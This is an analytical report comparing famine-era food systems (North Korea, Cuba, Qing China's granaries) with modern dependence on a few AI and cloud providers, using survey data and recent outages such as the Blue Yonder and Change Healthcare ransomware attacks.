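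Even so, by January 1994 more than 50,000 Cubans had developed neuropathy, a nerve disease that damaged their eyesight or caused numbness and pain in their limbs. Poor nutrition was a major cause, and in 1993 the government gave vitamins to the whole population. Anemia and tuberculosis became more common, and the death rate among old people was 20 percent higher in 1993 than in 1982. But infant mortality stayed low. Health spending per person grew by 34 percent between 1990 and 1999, according to *Nutrition transition in Cuba in the nineties*.

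### Why did only one country have a famine?

Cubans started with more food than North Koreans. Haggard and Noland estimate that 457 grams of grain supply 1,600 calories, so a North Korean office worker's 1992 ration supplied about 1,700, less than the average Cuban ate in 1993, the worst year. North Koreans also ate some vegetables and other foods, but they could lose much less food before they starved.

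The two governments also shared out the shortage differently. Cuba's cut rations for nearly everyone, while North Korea's let whole provinces go without. Haggard and Noland calculate that North Korea's grain, shared equally, would have met people's minimum needs throughout the 1990s. They warn that the harvest figures are unreliable, and Lee thinks food was scarce in general. But the government could have bought more food. It cut its commercial food imports as aid arrived, and in 1999 it bought 40 fighter jets. Vietnam also lost its Soviet trade, but it nearly tripled its exports between 1990 and 1995 by opening its economy, while North Korea's exports fell by more than half.

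Letting people find substitutes explains less than it first seems to, because Cuba opened its farmers' markets only after the worst year. The markets cannot have prevented a famine in 1993, when gardens and illegal trade probably helped more. They may have sped up the recovery, which began around 1995.

North Korea received far more aid than Cuba, so aid does not explain Cuba's escape either. But the aid came late. North Korea approached the World Food Programme in 1991 but showed the visiting team no sign of special need, and large shipments arrived only in 1996. Aid supplied about 14 percent of the country's food between 1995 and 1998.

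Cuba's climate gave it an advantage over North Korea. Cubans can grow vegetables all year, whereas North Koreans depend heavily on the autumn harvest, and their stocks run low by spring. During the North Korean famine, these shortages could begin as early as December.

North Korea's leaders may also have learned of the shortage too late. Defectors described local officials who falsified harvest reports and aides who kept bad news from the country's ruler, Kim Il-sung. Cuban doctors, by contrast, counted and investigated the neuropathy cases. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that elections and a free press prevent famines because they make it harder for a government to ignore hunger. Cuba avoided a famine even though it had neither.

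Cuba's case shows that a country could lose its Soviet trade, ration food through the state and still avoid mass starvation. We can't tell from the comparison which of Cuba's advantages mattered most, because the two countries differed in all of them at once. Comparing regions within North Korea is more informative, since they had the same government and lost the same trade. Pyongyang's residents depended more on the PDS than people in the northeast did but fared better, which makes allocation look especially important.

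| | North Korea | Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence share | 60 to 70 percent of people relied on the PDS | Nearly every household had a ration book, and about half of all food was imported |
| Substitutes | Private plots, foraging, illegal trade, later markets and aid | Gardens and illegal trade, with farmers' markets from 1994 |
| Buffer | Two weeks between rations in towns, up to a year on farms | Little stored food, but a better-fed population and rations that kept coming |
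| Restart | Rations never fully recovered, and markets took over much of the work | Rations never stopped, and supplies improved from about 1995 |

North Korea's army may have had another buffer in its grain stocks. Estimates range from 400,000 to 1.5 million tons, enough to meet the whole country's normal demand for roughly three to ten weeks. Nobody outside the government knows how much grain there was or how much reached civilians.

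## Can a center make people safer before it fails?

A central government can move food from places that have enough to places that do not. China's Qing government did this for much of the eighteenth century, whereas North Korea's government let whole provinces go without grain. Will and Wong (1991), in *Nourish the People*, used officials' reports to the emperor to work out how the Qing granaries bought, stored and released grain.

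### How the granaries worked

The magistrate who governed a county also ran its "ever-normal" granary. His staff bought grain in autumn, when it was cheap, and sold it below the market price in spring, when the last harvest was running out. They also lent grain to farmers and gave it away after disasters. The usual rule was to release 30 percent of the stock each year, partly because grain spoiled within a few years. Some rural areas also had community granaries, where local people managed the stock and lent grain to farmers until the harvest, usually at 10 percent interest.

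The spring sales often brought in too little money to buy back the same amount of grain in autumn. The government made up the difference with tax money, rice it had collected for the capital, and grain that people gave in exchange for academic degrees. Will and Wong estimate that the whole system cost 0.5 to 1.25 million taels (Chinese ounces) of silver a year, or at most about 2 percent of government revenue.

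Between 1740 and 1795 the granaries held an average of 36 million shi of grain, at least on paper. A person ate about 5 shi (a measure of volume) of unhusked grain a year. China had roughly 200 to 300 million people, so the granaries could have fed everyone for only 9 to 13 days. But harvests rarely fail everywhere at once, and the same grain could have fed about 3 percent of the population for a year.

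Officials therefore moved grain to wherever it was short. In 1745 they sent 100,000 shi of rice from Jiangxi to neighboring Hunan, and 40,000 shi of that went on to Guangxi. Six years later they sent 200,000 shi from Hunan to Jiangxi. Such shipments were expensive. Moving 150,000 shi from Sichuan down to the lower Yangzi in 1753 cost about 0.68 taels per shi, probably more than the grain was worth.

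Will and Wong estimate that in years of large releases, the granaries fed between 2 and 10 percent of a province's people for two months. Feeding 5 percent for that long would have taken less than 1 percent of the province's food for the year. Nearly everyone lived on grain they had grown or bought, so this was far from pooling. The dependence share was tiny on average but high for the poorest families in spring.

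### Drought and flood in the 1740s

Northern China had extreme heat in 1743, which *Processes, spatial patterns, and impacts of the 1743 extreme-heat event* (Tao, Su and colleagues, 2024) traces through historical documents. Drought struck Zhili, the province around Beijing, that year and the next. Qing officials had standard measures for such a crisis. They surveyed the damage, sorted households by need, handed out rations, sold grain cheaply, cut taxes, and opened soup kitchens and shelters. Historians came to treat the relief of 1743–44 as a model of what the system could do. According to *North China famine, 1876-79*, it was one of several times in the eighteenth century that the state kept a serious drought from causing mass starvation. Zhili was unusually well placed, though, because the tax rice for the capital arrived there by canal.

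More detailed figures survive for the 1746 floods in a poor region farther south, described in *A Chinese Lesson for New Orleans (and elsewhere)* (Dunstan 2007). In three counties, officials judged 834,390 people eligible for relief. They planned to spend about 305,000 taels, well over twice what the government normally collected from these counties in a year. Most of the money was for food. At the officials' price of one tael per shi, the food budget would have bought each person about seven weeks' supply, assuming the grain was husked. Officials later extended the relief, so the final amount was larger.

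The counties could not have paid for this themselves. Families could not have relied on their own stores either, because the water had swept away many of them along with the crops. A household's store is often a poor backup for its harvest because one flood can destroy both without reaching a granary two provinces away. But central help was slow. The floods began in July, and even the poorest households would not receive winter rations until mid-October. Dunstan notes that most people faced a gap between the emergency food and these rations.

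A comparison of two droughts under the previous dynasty also suggests that central relief saves lives. Tian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancement of state response capability and famine mitigation*, found that famine was less severe in the drought of 1585–1588 than in the one of 1483–1486, and they attribute this partly to a richer state that could send more relief. But relief was not the only difference, because farmers had also brought more land under cultivation by then.

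### The famine of 1876–1879

From the 1760s, officials in several provinces released less grain. Some feared that the state's autumn purchases were driving up prices, and others thought people didn't need cheap grain after a good harvest. Wars later depleted the reserves. Hubei province was supposed to hold 1.9 million shi, but in 1814, ten years after a rebellion there ended, it had about 456,000. During the much larger civil wars of the 1850s and 1860s, most of the remaining grain went to soldiers or to relief, and the government never rebuilt the system.

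In 1876 drought began in five northern Chinese provinces with about 108 million people, and in 1877 the rains failed almost completely. Between 9.5 and 13 million people died. In Shanxi, the worst-hit province, relief offices gave out 10.7 million taels of silver but only 1 million shi of grain, enough to feed the province for less than ten days. Silver is much less useful to hungry people when merchants have little grain to sell.

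The government had never been the only source of help. *Elite or State* (2019) notes that officials and local elites had both softened high grain prices in the eighteenth century, and the historian Fuller stresses how many groups gave relief in China's past famines. In the 1870s, scholars and merchants from the rich lower Yangzi region raised more than a million taels, and a committee of foreigners in Shanghai distributed about 200,000. But the central government gave more than 5 million taels in direct aid, and private donors had no power to order shipments of grain between provinces.

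Not all these deaths were due to the loss of the granaries. The drought was exceptionally severe, and the treasury was nearly empty after decades of war. Officials also disagreed about whether to spend what was left on famine relief, coastal defense or a campaign to recover territory in the northwest. Full granaries could probably have saved many people in the first year, but they would have run low in a drought as long as this one.

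### A hundred districts and one center

A simple model shows how a center can reduce average losses while putting every district at risk. Suppose a country has a hundred districts, and each runs out of food one year in ten, independently of the others. On average, ten districts fail each year. Now suppose a center stores enough food to rescue up to twenty of them. More than twenty fail only about once in 1,200 years, so while the center works, it almost always rescues everyone. But one year in a hundred the center breaks down, and all hundred districts fail with it. With the center, the average loss is about one district a year instead of ten.

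This choice looks easy if we assume that a hundred districts failing together do ten times as much harm as ten. But if harm grows with the square of the share that fails, they do a hundred times as much, and if it grows with the cube, a thousand times. The table gives the average harm per year, on a scale where 1 is the harm done when every district fails.

| Harm grows with | No center | One center |
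|---|---|---|
| The share that fails | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| The square of the share | 0.0109 | 0.010 |
| The cube of the share | 0.0013 | 0.010 |

The figure for the center is the same in every row because it comes almost entirely from the one year in a hundred when everything fails. Without a center, the average share of 0.1 squared is 0.01, and year-to-year variation adds 0.0009, so the two arrangements are nearly equal with squared harm. With cubed harm, the center is about eight times worse and would have to break down less than once in 780 years to be worth having.

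Harm might well grow this way because people in a failed district usually get help from neighboring districts, which can sell them grain, take in their children, hire them, and lend them seed and oxen for the next planting. If ten districts fail, each still has plenty of neighbors that can help, but if all hundred fail, people have nowhere to go and nobody to borrow from. People who left the Mycenaean palace regions could go to Achaea or the islands, but many people in Shanxi in 1877 had neighbors who were starving too.

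But neighbors can help only if people and food can move. In North Korea, where the government restricted travel and trade, a family in one hungry province may have been almost as badly off as in a nationwide famine. If so, harm would grow roughly in proportion to the number of hungry districts, and a center would look much better. The square and the cube are only illustrations, and the pattern surely differs from place to place.

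Real droughts also hit many districts at once. If a drought hits exactly fifty districts one year in a hundred, the cubed harm without a center roughly doubles. A working center could rescue twenty of the fifty, so the cubed harm with a center barely changes. By this measure, having a center would then be about four times worse than having none, instead of eight. But a center may be more likely to break down in a drought, when its taxes and deliveries shrink.

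### When people give up their own stores

The model assumes that when the center breaks down, districts with good harvests fail too. That would be true of a pooling center that had collected their grain, but not of one that only topped up supplies after bad harvests, as the Qing granaries did. If a center of the second kind broke down, only the ten or so districts with failed harvests would go hungry. The average loss would be a tenth of a district a year, and the center would be better than no center however fast harm grows.

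A reliable center can gradually turn from a help in bad years into something everybody needs, even if each family makes sensible choices. Without the center, a family needs its own store of grain one year in ten. With it, the family needs the store only when its harvest and the center fail in the same year, which in the model happens once in a thousand years. Keeping the store still costs as much as before, because some of the grain spoils and the family could have sold it. It therefore makes sense for the family to sell its spare grain. It might also plant cotton instead of millet or move to a city. When the center finally breaks down, even families in districts with good weather may then have too little to eat.

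There is some evidence of this in China, though it concerns local officials rather than families. Shiue (2004), in *Local Granaries and Central Government Disaster Relief*, found that granaries held less grain in provinces that received central relief more often. Shiue sees this as moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else will cover their losses. But frequent disasters alone could produce the same pattern, because they both empty a province's granaries and bring in relief.

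Gansu, in the dry northwest, fits both explanations. The central government decided to send it 3 million taels for grain in 1766 and added 800,000 the next year, but its granaries stayed far below target. In 1781, investigators discovered that officials there had reported false contributions. Gansu also had poor harvests and many soldiers to feed, so even honest officials would have struggled to keep its granaries full.

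Will and Wong think the granaries increased the total amount of grain in storage. They argue that because the state subsidized the granaries heavily, it must have stored more than merchants would have. If it had made a profit by buying in autumn and selling in spring, they reason, it would only have replaced merchants who could have done the same. This is a good argument about the total, but it doesn't show how much private storage the state displaced. A merchant who held grain until spring had to compete with a granary selling below the market price. Nobody knows how much grain families and merchants kept, so we can't tell how much their stores shrank.

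Will and Wong also suggest that, without state grain, farmers would have planted more food and less of other crops. If so, the granaries had allowed them to specialize. That probably made them richer in most years, an advantage the model leaves out, but it also made them more dependent on buying food. By the 1870s the granaries had been declining for about eighty years, which gave people who could afford it time to rebuild their own stores.

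### Regional stores under shared rules

Dividing the center is one way to keep most of the benefit. Suppose five regional centers each look after twenty districts, store enough grain to rescue four, and break down independently one year in a hundred. About 1.3 districts fail in an average year, slightly more than with a single center, because five or more harvests fail in any given region about once in 23 years. If the regions agree to lend each other spare grain, the loss returns to about one district a year. But a breakdown affects twenty districts instead of a hundred, and neighboring regions can help them. Average cubed harm is less than 0.0005, compared with 0.010 with a single center and 0.0013 with no center.

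This works only if the regional centers fail independently. If just one in ten of each center's breakdowns comes from a shared cause that stops all five, cubed harm rises to about 0.0014, and the advantage over having no center disappears. The shared cause might be a war, an order from the capital or, for AI providers, an outage at a cloud provider they all use.

Qing officials tried something similar on a smaller scale. After the drought of 1743–44, the governor-general of Zhili noticed that 70 to 80 percent of the province's community granaries stood close to the ever-normal granaries, where they were little use to remote villages. His successor planned 1,005 rural granaries for 39,687 villages, nearly all within about 10 kilometers of the people they served. It is not clear how many he built, but four counties with surviving records had only twenty in total.

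Small local stores also need someone to check them. In Jiangsu, where officials did little checking, borrowers in 1770 owed more than half of the grain the community granaries were supposed to hold. But supervision gave officials a chance to use the grain for other purposes. In Shandong they moved much of it into the county towns, away from the villages. In Anhui the governor decided in 1772 to keep only 400,000 of the community granaries' 753,000 shi, sell the rest cheaply after bad harvests, and spend the money on public works such as canals and dikes.

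A center can inspect districts' food stores in good years and punish officials who let them run down. The Qing government did this when it was most active, and an official's record on food supply could affect his career. Refusing to help districts that had neglected their stores would be less practical, because people would go hungry for their officials' neglect, and few governments would want that.

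The shared rules also have to limit what the center can take. Yunnan, in the far southwest, had both ever-normal and community granaries, so it seemed to have two separate reserves. During a war with Burma, the army took more than 300,000 shi from the ever-normal granaries in 1768 and about 300,000 from the community granaries in 1770. The province was then suffering its worst floods and droughts in more than a century. An audit in 1799 found that its community granaries still held only about half the grain they were supposed to have.

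## How far do logistics, payments and administration rely on a few AI providers?

AI providers supply models that other organizations use to make forecasts, write text, make decisions and, increasingly, operate other software. Customers buy this work one request at a time and can't store it as a granary stores food. If a provider stops, they can rely only on what their staff and older software can still do.

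The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how much they depend on it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent. But someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would hardly notice losing it, while a warehouse that plans every trip with AI might have to shut down.

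### Who takes the last step

An AI system can advise a person, prepare an action for a person to approve, or act unattended. The table gives typical examples.

| Function | Advice | Action after approval | Unattended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Forecast next month's demand | Draft a purchase order for a buyer to sign | Direct robots around a warehouse |
| Payments | Flag an odd transfer for an analyst | Fill an online basket for a customer to pay for | Decline a card payment |
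| Administration | Summarize a benefit claimant's file | Draft a decision letter for an officer to sign | Sort incoming mail |

Companies have used software to plan delivery routes and reorder stock for decades, since before today's AI companies existed. Most of these programs use mathematics designed for the purpose, and many can run on a company's own machines. Companies now also use language models for tasks that used to need a person to read and write, such as comparing suppliers' quotes or asking a trucking firm why a container is late.

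Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and that DeepFleet, a new AI model, would cut the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. Nobody approves each robot's trip, but Amazon built the model itself. If it could go back to its previous traffic software, it would presumably lose about as much time as DeepFleet saves, not the whole service. Smaller shippers can rarely afford to build their own models, so they are more likely to rent them.

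Card fraud checks also have to run unattended, because a shop's terminal waits only a second or two for an answer. In May 2025 the payments company Stripe reported that a model it had trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection rate for "card testing" attacks on large businesses from 59 to 97 percent. In these attacks, thieves try out stolen card numbers. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* covers a 2026 survey by the software supplier Finastra, in which 71 percent of financial firms were running or piloting AI for risk management and fraud detection. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using other software) that look for fraud during live calls to contact centers.

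Stripe trained its own fraud model, and Amazon trained its own model for its robots. A shop that takes payments through Stripe still depends on Stripe, but not necessarily on a company like OpenAI.

Agents that buy things are at an earlier stage. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs programs in which firms can test new AI products. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), an FCA official told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that applications to these programs had risen by about half in a year and that several were to pilot payments by agents.

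The Bank of England is a large user of AI in administration. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees, about one for every three people, and expects to have 5,000. These figures don't show which work would stop without the agents. A central bank's paperwork is also less urgent than a benefit claim, where a delay can leave a family unable to pay the rent.

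Human approval can catch a wrong decision, but it gives little protection against an outage. Suppose a benefits office needs 100 caseworkers to decide 1,000 claims a day by hand. It then rents an AI model that reads the files and drafts the decisions. Each caseworker can check 25 drafts a day, so the office keeps only 40 caseworkers to decide the same number of claims. If the model stops, those 40 can decide only 400 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 600 a day. The office's dependence share is 60 percent even though a person approves every decision.

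If the office had kept all 100 caseworkers, it could have gone back to working by hand without a backlog. But it would have been paying 60 people it rarely needed, much as a family in a district with a reliable granary pays to keep grain it rarely eats.

Some companies expect AI to help them cut costs. InfoCom's *Moody's* (2026), a Greek report on an assessment by the credit rating agency Moody's, describes a £13 billion strategy at Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank. Under the strategy, Lloyds plans to use AI to win customers and work more efficiently, and to cut costs by £2 billion. The chief executive said the cuts would affect jobs but also spoke of retraining and new hiring. It is too early to know how much manual capacity banks will keep.

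### What British financial firms report

Some of the most detailed figures on AI use come from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey firms every few years. The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on October 26, 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin summarizes it in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Of the 196 responding firms, 86 percent used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022. Generative AI made up 56 percent of the AI systems they reported. The closest comparable figure for 2024 was 17 percent.

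Eighty percent of firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions that people then decided on and carried out. Only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to start payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers.

These percentages come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, according to Legal 500, so 2 percent is about two firms. They can be compared only loosely with the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covered 118 firms, because the mix of firms and the questions have both changed since. Firms that use AI may also be more willing to answer. Finastra's survey found that all but 1 percent of British financial firms used AI, but Finastra sells software to financial firms.

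Global surveys suggest that financial firms still use AI mainly for internal work. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the most common use was process automation, which 79 percent of firms had at least piloted. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with AI agents but only about 21 percent had moved beyond pilots.

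In Britain, outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems the firms reported, but 53 percent of the high-materiality ones, which are roughly those that matter most to a firm's business. The ten largest users had 43 percent of all the systems and 62 percent of the high-materiality ones. If several of those ten rented from the same provider, its failure could do far more damage than one would expect from the number of firms affected.

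### Chips, clouds, models and applications

When a caseworker clicks "summarize" on a file, the request relies on several companies. The application, perhaps a case-management program, sends the file to a model made by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model runs in a data center that often belongs to a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers) such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The computers contain specialized chips, many designed by Nvidia and manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan.

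If TSMC stopped making chips, data centers could keep running on the ones they had, and the shortage would build over months or years. If the cloud provider or the model company stopped operating, the caseworker's next request would fail. Concentration among chipmakers therefore mainly threatens prices and growth, while concentration among cloud and model providers can interrupt daily work.

Buyers may not know which companies they depend on. IBM has built OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use for clients. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft. An agency that hired IBM and also bought directly from OpenAI might think it had two suppliers, but the failure of one model could stop both services.

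Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a sector can come to share a dependency without any firm being able to see it. Each firm knows its own contracts but not those of its competitors or its suppliers' suppliers.

### Mapping who supplies whom

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces these connections through public documents. It starts with 36 organizations that provide large models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and China's DeepSeek. For each one, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022 for words such as "partnership," "investment" and "licensing," and downloaded the news articles, press releases and company blogs it found. A language model then read each document twice and listed every relationship it found between two organizations, with its type and direction.

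The team merged different names for the same organization and dropped organizations that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 organizations and 37,472 relationships. They checked a random sample of 50 extracted relationships against the original documents. Forty-five were right on every point checked and one had the wrong status. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the pages had disappeared.

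The team then measured how unevenly companies shared these relationships. One measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has the same number and 1 when a single company has them all. Another was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of all the companies' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is easier to interpret. If ten companies each have a tenth of the market, the HHI is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the reciprocal is 10. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 percent, the HHI is 0.38 and the reciprocal is 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal companies.

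| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share held by the top tenth | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The model network has 1,204 companies, but its relationships are as concentrated as if 27.6 companies shared them equally. For chips and computing, the equivalent is 18.4 companies out of 740.

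These figures cover buyers as well as sellers, so they don't measure how many providers a customer can choose from, and they can hide a monopoly. Suppose one company supplies 100 customers who have no other relationships, and each relationship counts toward both parties' totals, as seems to be the case here. The monopolist then has half of the overall total and each customer has half a percent. The HHI is about 0.25 and its reciprocal about 4, although there is only one supplier.

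The index also counts reports of relationships between companies, not money or use. It counts each kind of relationship between two companies once for every month in which it appears in a document. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, partly because journalists write about them so often. A county office's software subscription would probably never make the news, even if every benefit claim in the county went through it. Cen and colleagues expect concentration would look higher if they could weight companies by revenue.

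The choice of starting points may have pushed the results in the opposite direction. A program that looks up 36 organizations by name will find more about them than about others, which makes them seem more central. Nvidia, for instance, has over three times as many connections as its rival AMD to companies in other clusters of the chip and computing network. Nvidia is surely more important than AMD, but unlike AMD, it was also one of the 36 starting points.

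The direction of supply is probably more reliable than the exact figures. TSMC ranked furthest upstream, meaning it mostly supplies others, and public authorities ranked near the downstream end. U.S. federal agencies had 330 reported supply relationships, 161 of them involving models, and appeared almost entirely as customers. Uber, which moves passengers and meals, was also far downstream.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share fell during 2023 but have risen since, even as more companies joined the network. However, they report that 1/HHI also rose, which by their own definition means less concentration. This may be a slip in the text, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. If four companies have ten relationships each, the Gini coefficient is 0 and 1/HHI is 4. If ten newcomers then arrive with one relationship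 each, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.51 because the newcomers are so small, while 1/HHI rises to 6.1 because the original four now have a smaller share. Customers now have more choice. The rise in the Gini coefficient therefore does not prove that the largest providers have become harder to avoid.

### Market shares

The British surveys come closer to measuring what customers buy, because the firms surveyed name their suppliers. In 2024, the three most common cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of the relationships firms reported (Lewis Silkin, 2024). The top three model providers had 44 percent and the top three data providers 33 percent. By 2026, the top three cloud providers' share had risen to 79 percent, and the top three providers of models accessed over the internet through an API, a standard connection between programs, had 54 percent.

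These are still counts of relationships, so a bank that tries out a small provider for a month adds as much to the total as one that screens every payment with a large provider's model. Actual use looks more concentrated. In its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 32 percent of businesses' use of language models, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent. The market has changed quickly since, but if those shares were roughly right, 1/HHI was below 5, compared with 27.6 on the supply-chain map.

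Whether an AI provider is a single point of failure depends partly on how quickly its customers could switch to another, which the combined market share of the three largest providers does not show. With three providers each holding a quarter of the market, the loss of one would be a nuisance if every customer could switch in minutes, but dangerous if switching took months.

### Can customers simply switch?

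The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, and its section on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy instead. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that when hundreds of applications use the same model, one failure can disrupt them all at once. The failure could be an outage, or it could be a bias that distorts hiring, lending and the moderation of online posts at the same time. Moody's also warns that a stoppage at a large provider could spread quickly across customers and industries.

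There is a good case that AI models are easier to replace than the bearing factory that Soviet tractor plants relied on. Several companies sell models that can do much the same office work, and switching between them can take only a few lines of code. Customers can also download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and run them without the developer's permission.

By Menlo's estimate, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent in mid-2025. In the same research, only 11 percent of the teams surveyed had switched providers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the provider they already used and 23 percent had changed nothing. The market was growing fast, so much of the shift in share probably came from new work going to other companies. The shift is therefore better evidence that new customers have a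 choice than that existing ones can easily leave.

Most of the work of switching AI providers comes after the programmer has changed the code. Staff have written their instructions for one model, and another may respond to them differently. Someone has to decide which of the customer's files and software a new agent may access. Lawyers have to agree on who may see the data. Then the customer has to check that the new model does the job properly.

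The invented benefits office might test a replacement on 500 old claims. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to check each draft, that takes 83 hours, or a little over a week for two people. That is a manageable amount of work for a planned move, but the test helps during an outage only if the office has already done it. The results can also go out of date, because providers change their models. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a group that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, said firms may have little control over such updates, which often come at short notice.

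In the 2026 British survey, firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving. For AI systems built in-house, 77 percent of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24 percent for systems from outside suppliers. Most relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract for those outside systems. A firm that doesn't know how a system works will find it harder to tell whether a replacement works as well.

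Firms would probably find it harder to switch cloud providers than to switch AI models. A firm often keeps its data, passwords and other software with the same cloud provider, so if it switches, it has to move all of these or make them work across two companies. In July 2026 Britain brought four cloud providers under direct supervision as critical third parties, according to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. It did not include any company that only makes models.

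Open-weight models solve part of the problem. A developer can't withdraw or change a copy that a customer has already downloaded. But the customer still needs computers powerful enough to run it, and most organizations would rent them from a cloud provider. Menlo estimated that open models did 13 percent of businesses' AI work in mid-2025, down from 19 percent six months earlier. Better open models have come out since, so this share may have grown. A customer that rarely uses an open model can still keep one as a backup if it has somewhere to run it.

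Large banks also have some bargaining power because, as Moody's points out, they control their own data and have years of experience negotiating technology contracts. But Moody's also warns that a few dominant providers could gain more control over prices, and that the loss-making ones are under pressure to show profits. Being able to leave within six months gives a bank a strong position in price negotiations, but in an outage it needs to be able to leave within hours.

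Even well-prepared customers may find that alternative providers have no spare capacity. Simchi-Levi and colleagues saw this risk among Ford's suppliers, because if one failed, its other customers would turn to the same backups. If an AI provider with 32 percent of the market stopped and all its customers moved, the remaining providers would have to handle 47 percent more work. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium worried that computing capacity is also concentrated among a few providers, which could limit how firms respond to a disruption.

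If the benefits office finds a provider with spare capacity and has already tested that provider's model, it could resume deciding claims the same day. If it starts testing only when the first model stops, the two caseworkers will need about six working days to finish the tests, and by then about 3,600 people will be waiting for a decision.

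## What happened when shared digital systems failed in these three functions?

Real organizations have gone without shared digital systems for longer than the hypothetical benefits office would need to test a new model. In February 2024 criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which handled claims and payments for much of American medicine. That November an attack hit Blue Yonder, whose software ran supply chains for many retailers. In September 2025 a fire stopped hundreds of South Korean government services. These cases show how people are affected when a widely shared digital system stops working, although none was a failure of an AI provider.

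### Retailers without Blue Yonder

Blue Yonder's software tracks stock, runs warehouses and schedules staff. It had more than 3,000 customers in 76 countries, according to Insurance Journal (2024). On November 21, 2024, ransomware disrupted the systems that Blue Yonder hosted for some of them. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Blue Yonder said in its incident log, *Customer Update* (2024), that it saw no suspicious activity in a separate service it ran on Microsoft's cloud. The attack therefore probably affected only some of its customers, though the company didn't give a number there.

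A ransomware attack disabled the software Starbucks used to schedule its baristas and record their hours. It affected around 11,000 stores in North America, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. Managers wrote the hours down on paper, and Starbucks could run its payroll again within five days. Customers could buy coffee throughout. The scheduling system came back on December 12, three weeks after the attack, according to Dataconomy's *Starbucks restores systems after Blue Yonder ransomware attack* (2024).

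Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, had more to lose because some of its stock was perishable. Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024) reports that the chain lost its warehouse systems for fresh food, while those for frozen food and goods stored at room temperature kept working. Its chief executive, Rami Baitiéh, told LBC (2025) that for four days Morrisons could not see how much stock it had. The chain quickly found a workaround, but many products ran short, and more than two months after the attack its shelves were still not as well stocked as before.

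The attack also disrupted Morrisons' sales forecasts, which may help explain the slow recovery. Products that were out of stock had no sales even if customers wanted them, so sales records from those weeks would have been a poor guide to what to order next.

Sales growth at Morrisons' established stores slowed from 4.9 percent in the three months to October to 2.1 percent in the next quarter. One reason was the Blue Yonder failure, and another was a failure of Morrisons' own computers at Christmas, which disrupted deliveries. Full-year earnings were £835 million, the same as the year before, according to Morrisons (2026). The Record reported that Sainsbury's, a larger chain that also used Blue Yonder, had its service back within days.

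Morrisons could not recover the food it had thrown away or the sales it had missed. Someone also claimed to have stolen data from Blue Yonder, which was still investigating in December.

### American hospitals without Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, a company that passes claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers and helps send the payments back. Its software also checks whether patients are insured. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*, Change processes 15 billion transactions a year and handles one in three patient records. On February 21, 2024, a Russian ransomware group called ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of its systems.

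The hospitals still had their doctors, beds and drugs, but much of their income stopped arriving. The American Hospital Association surveyed about 1,000 hospitals between March 9 and 12, more than two weeks after the attack. Ninety-four percent reported financial effects, and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care. Nearly two in five said patients were having trouble getting care because insurers were slow to process advance approvals and other requests.

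These figures may overstate the damage to the average hospital, because the association was asking Congress for help at the time and hospitals in trouble had more reason to answer. The association also didn't measure how many patients became sicker because they had to wait.

Most hospitals found workarounds, but few of these worked well. In the same survey, 81 percent said their workarounds were only somewhat successful and another 11 percent said they had not worked, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *AHA* (2024). Rival clearinghouses existed, but two-thirds of hospitals said switching to one was difficult or very difficult.

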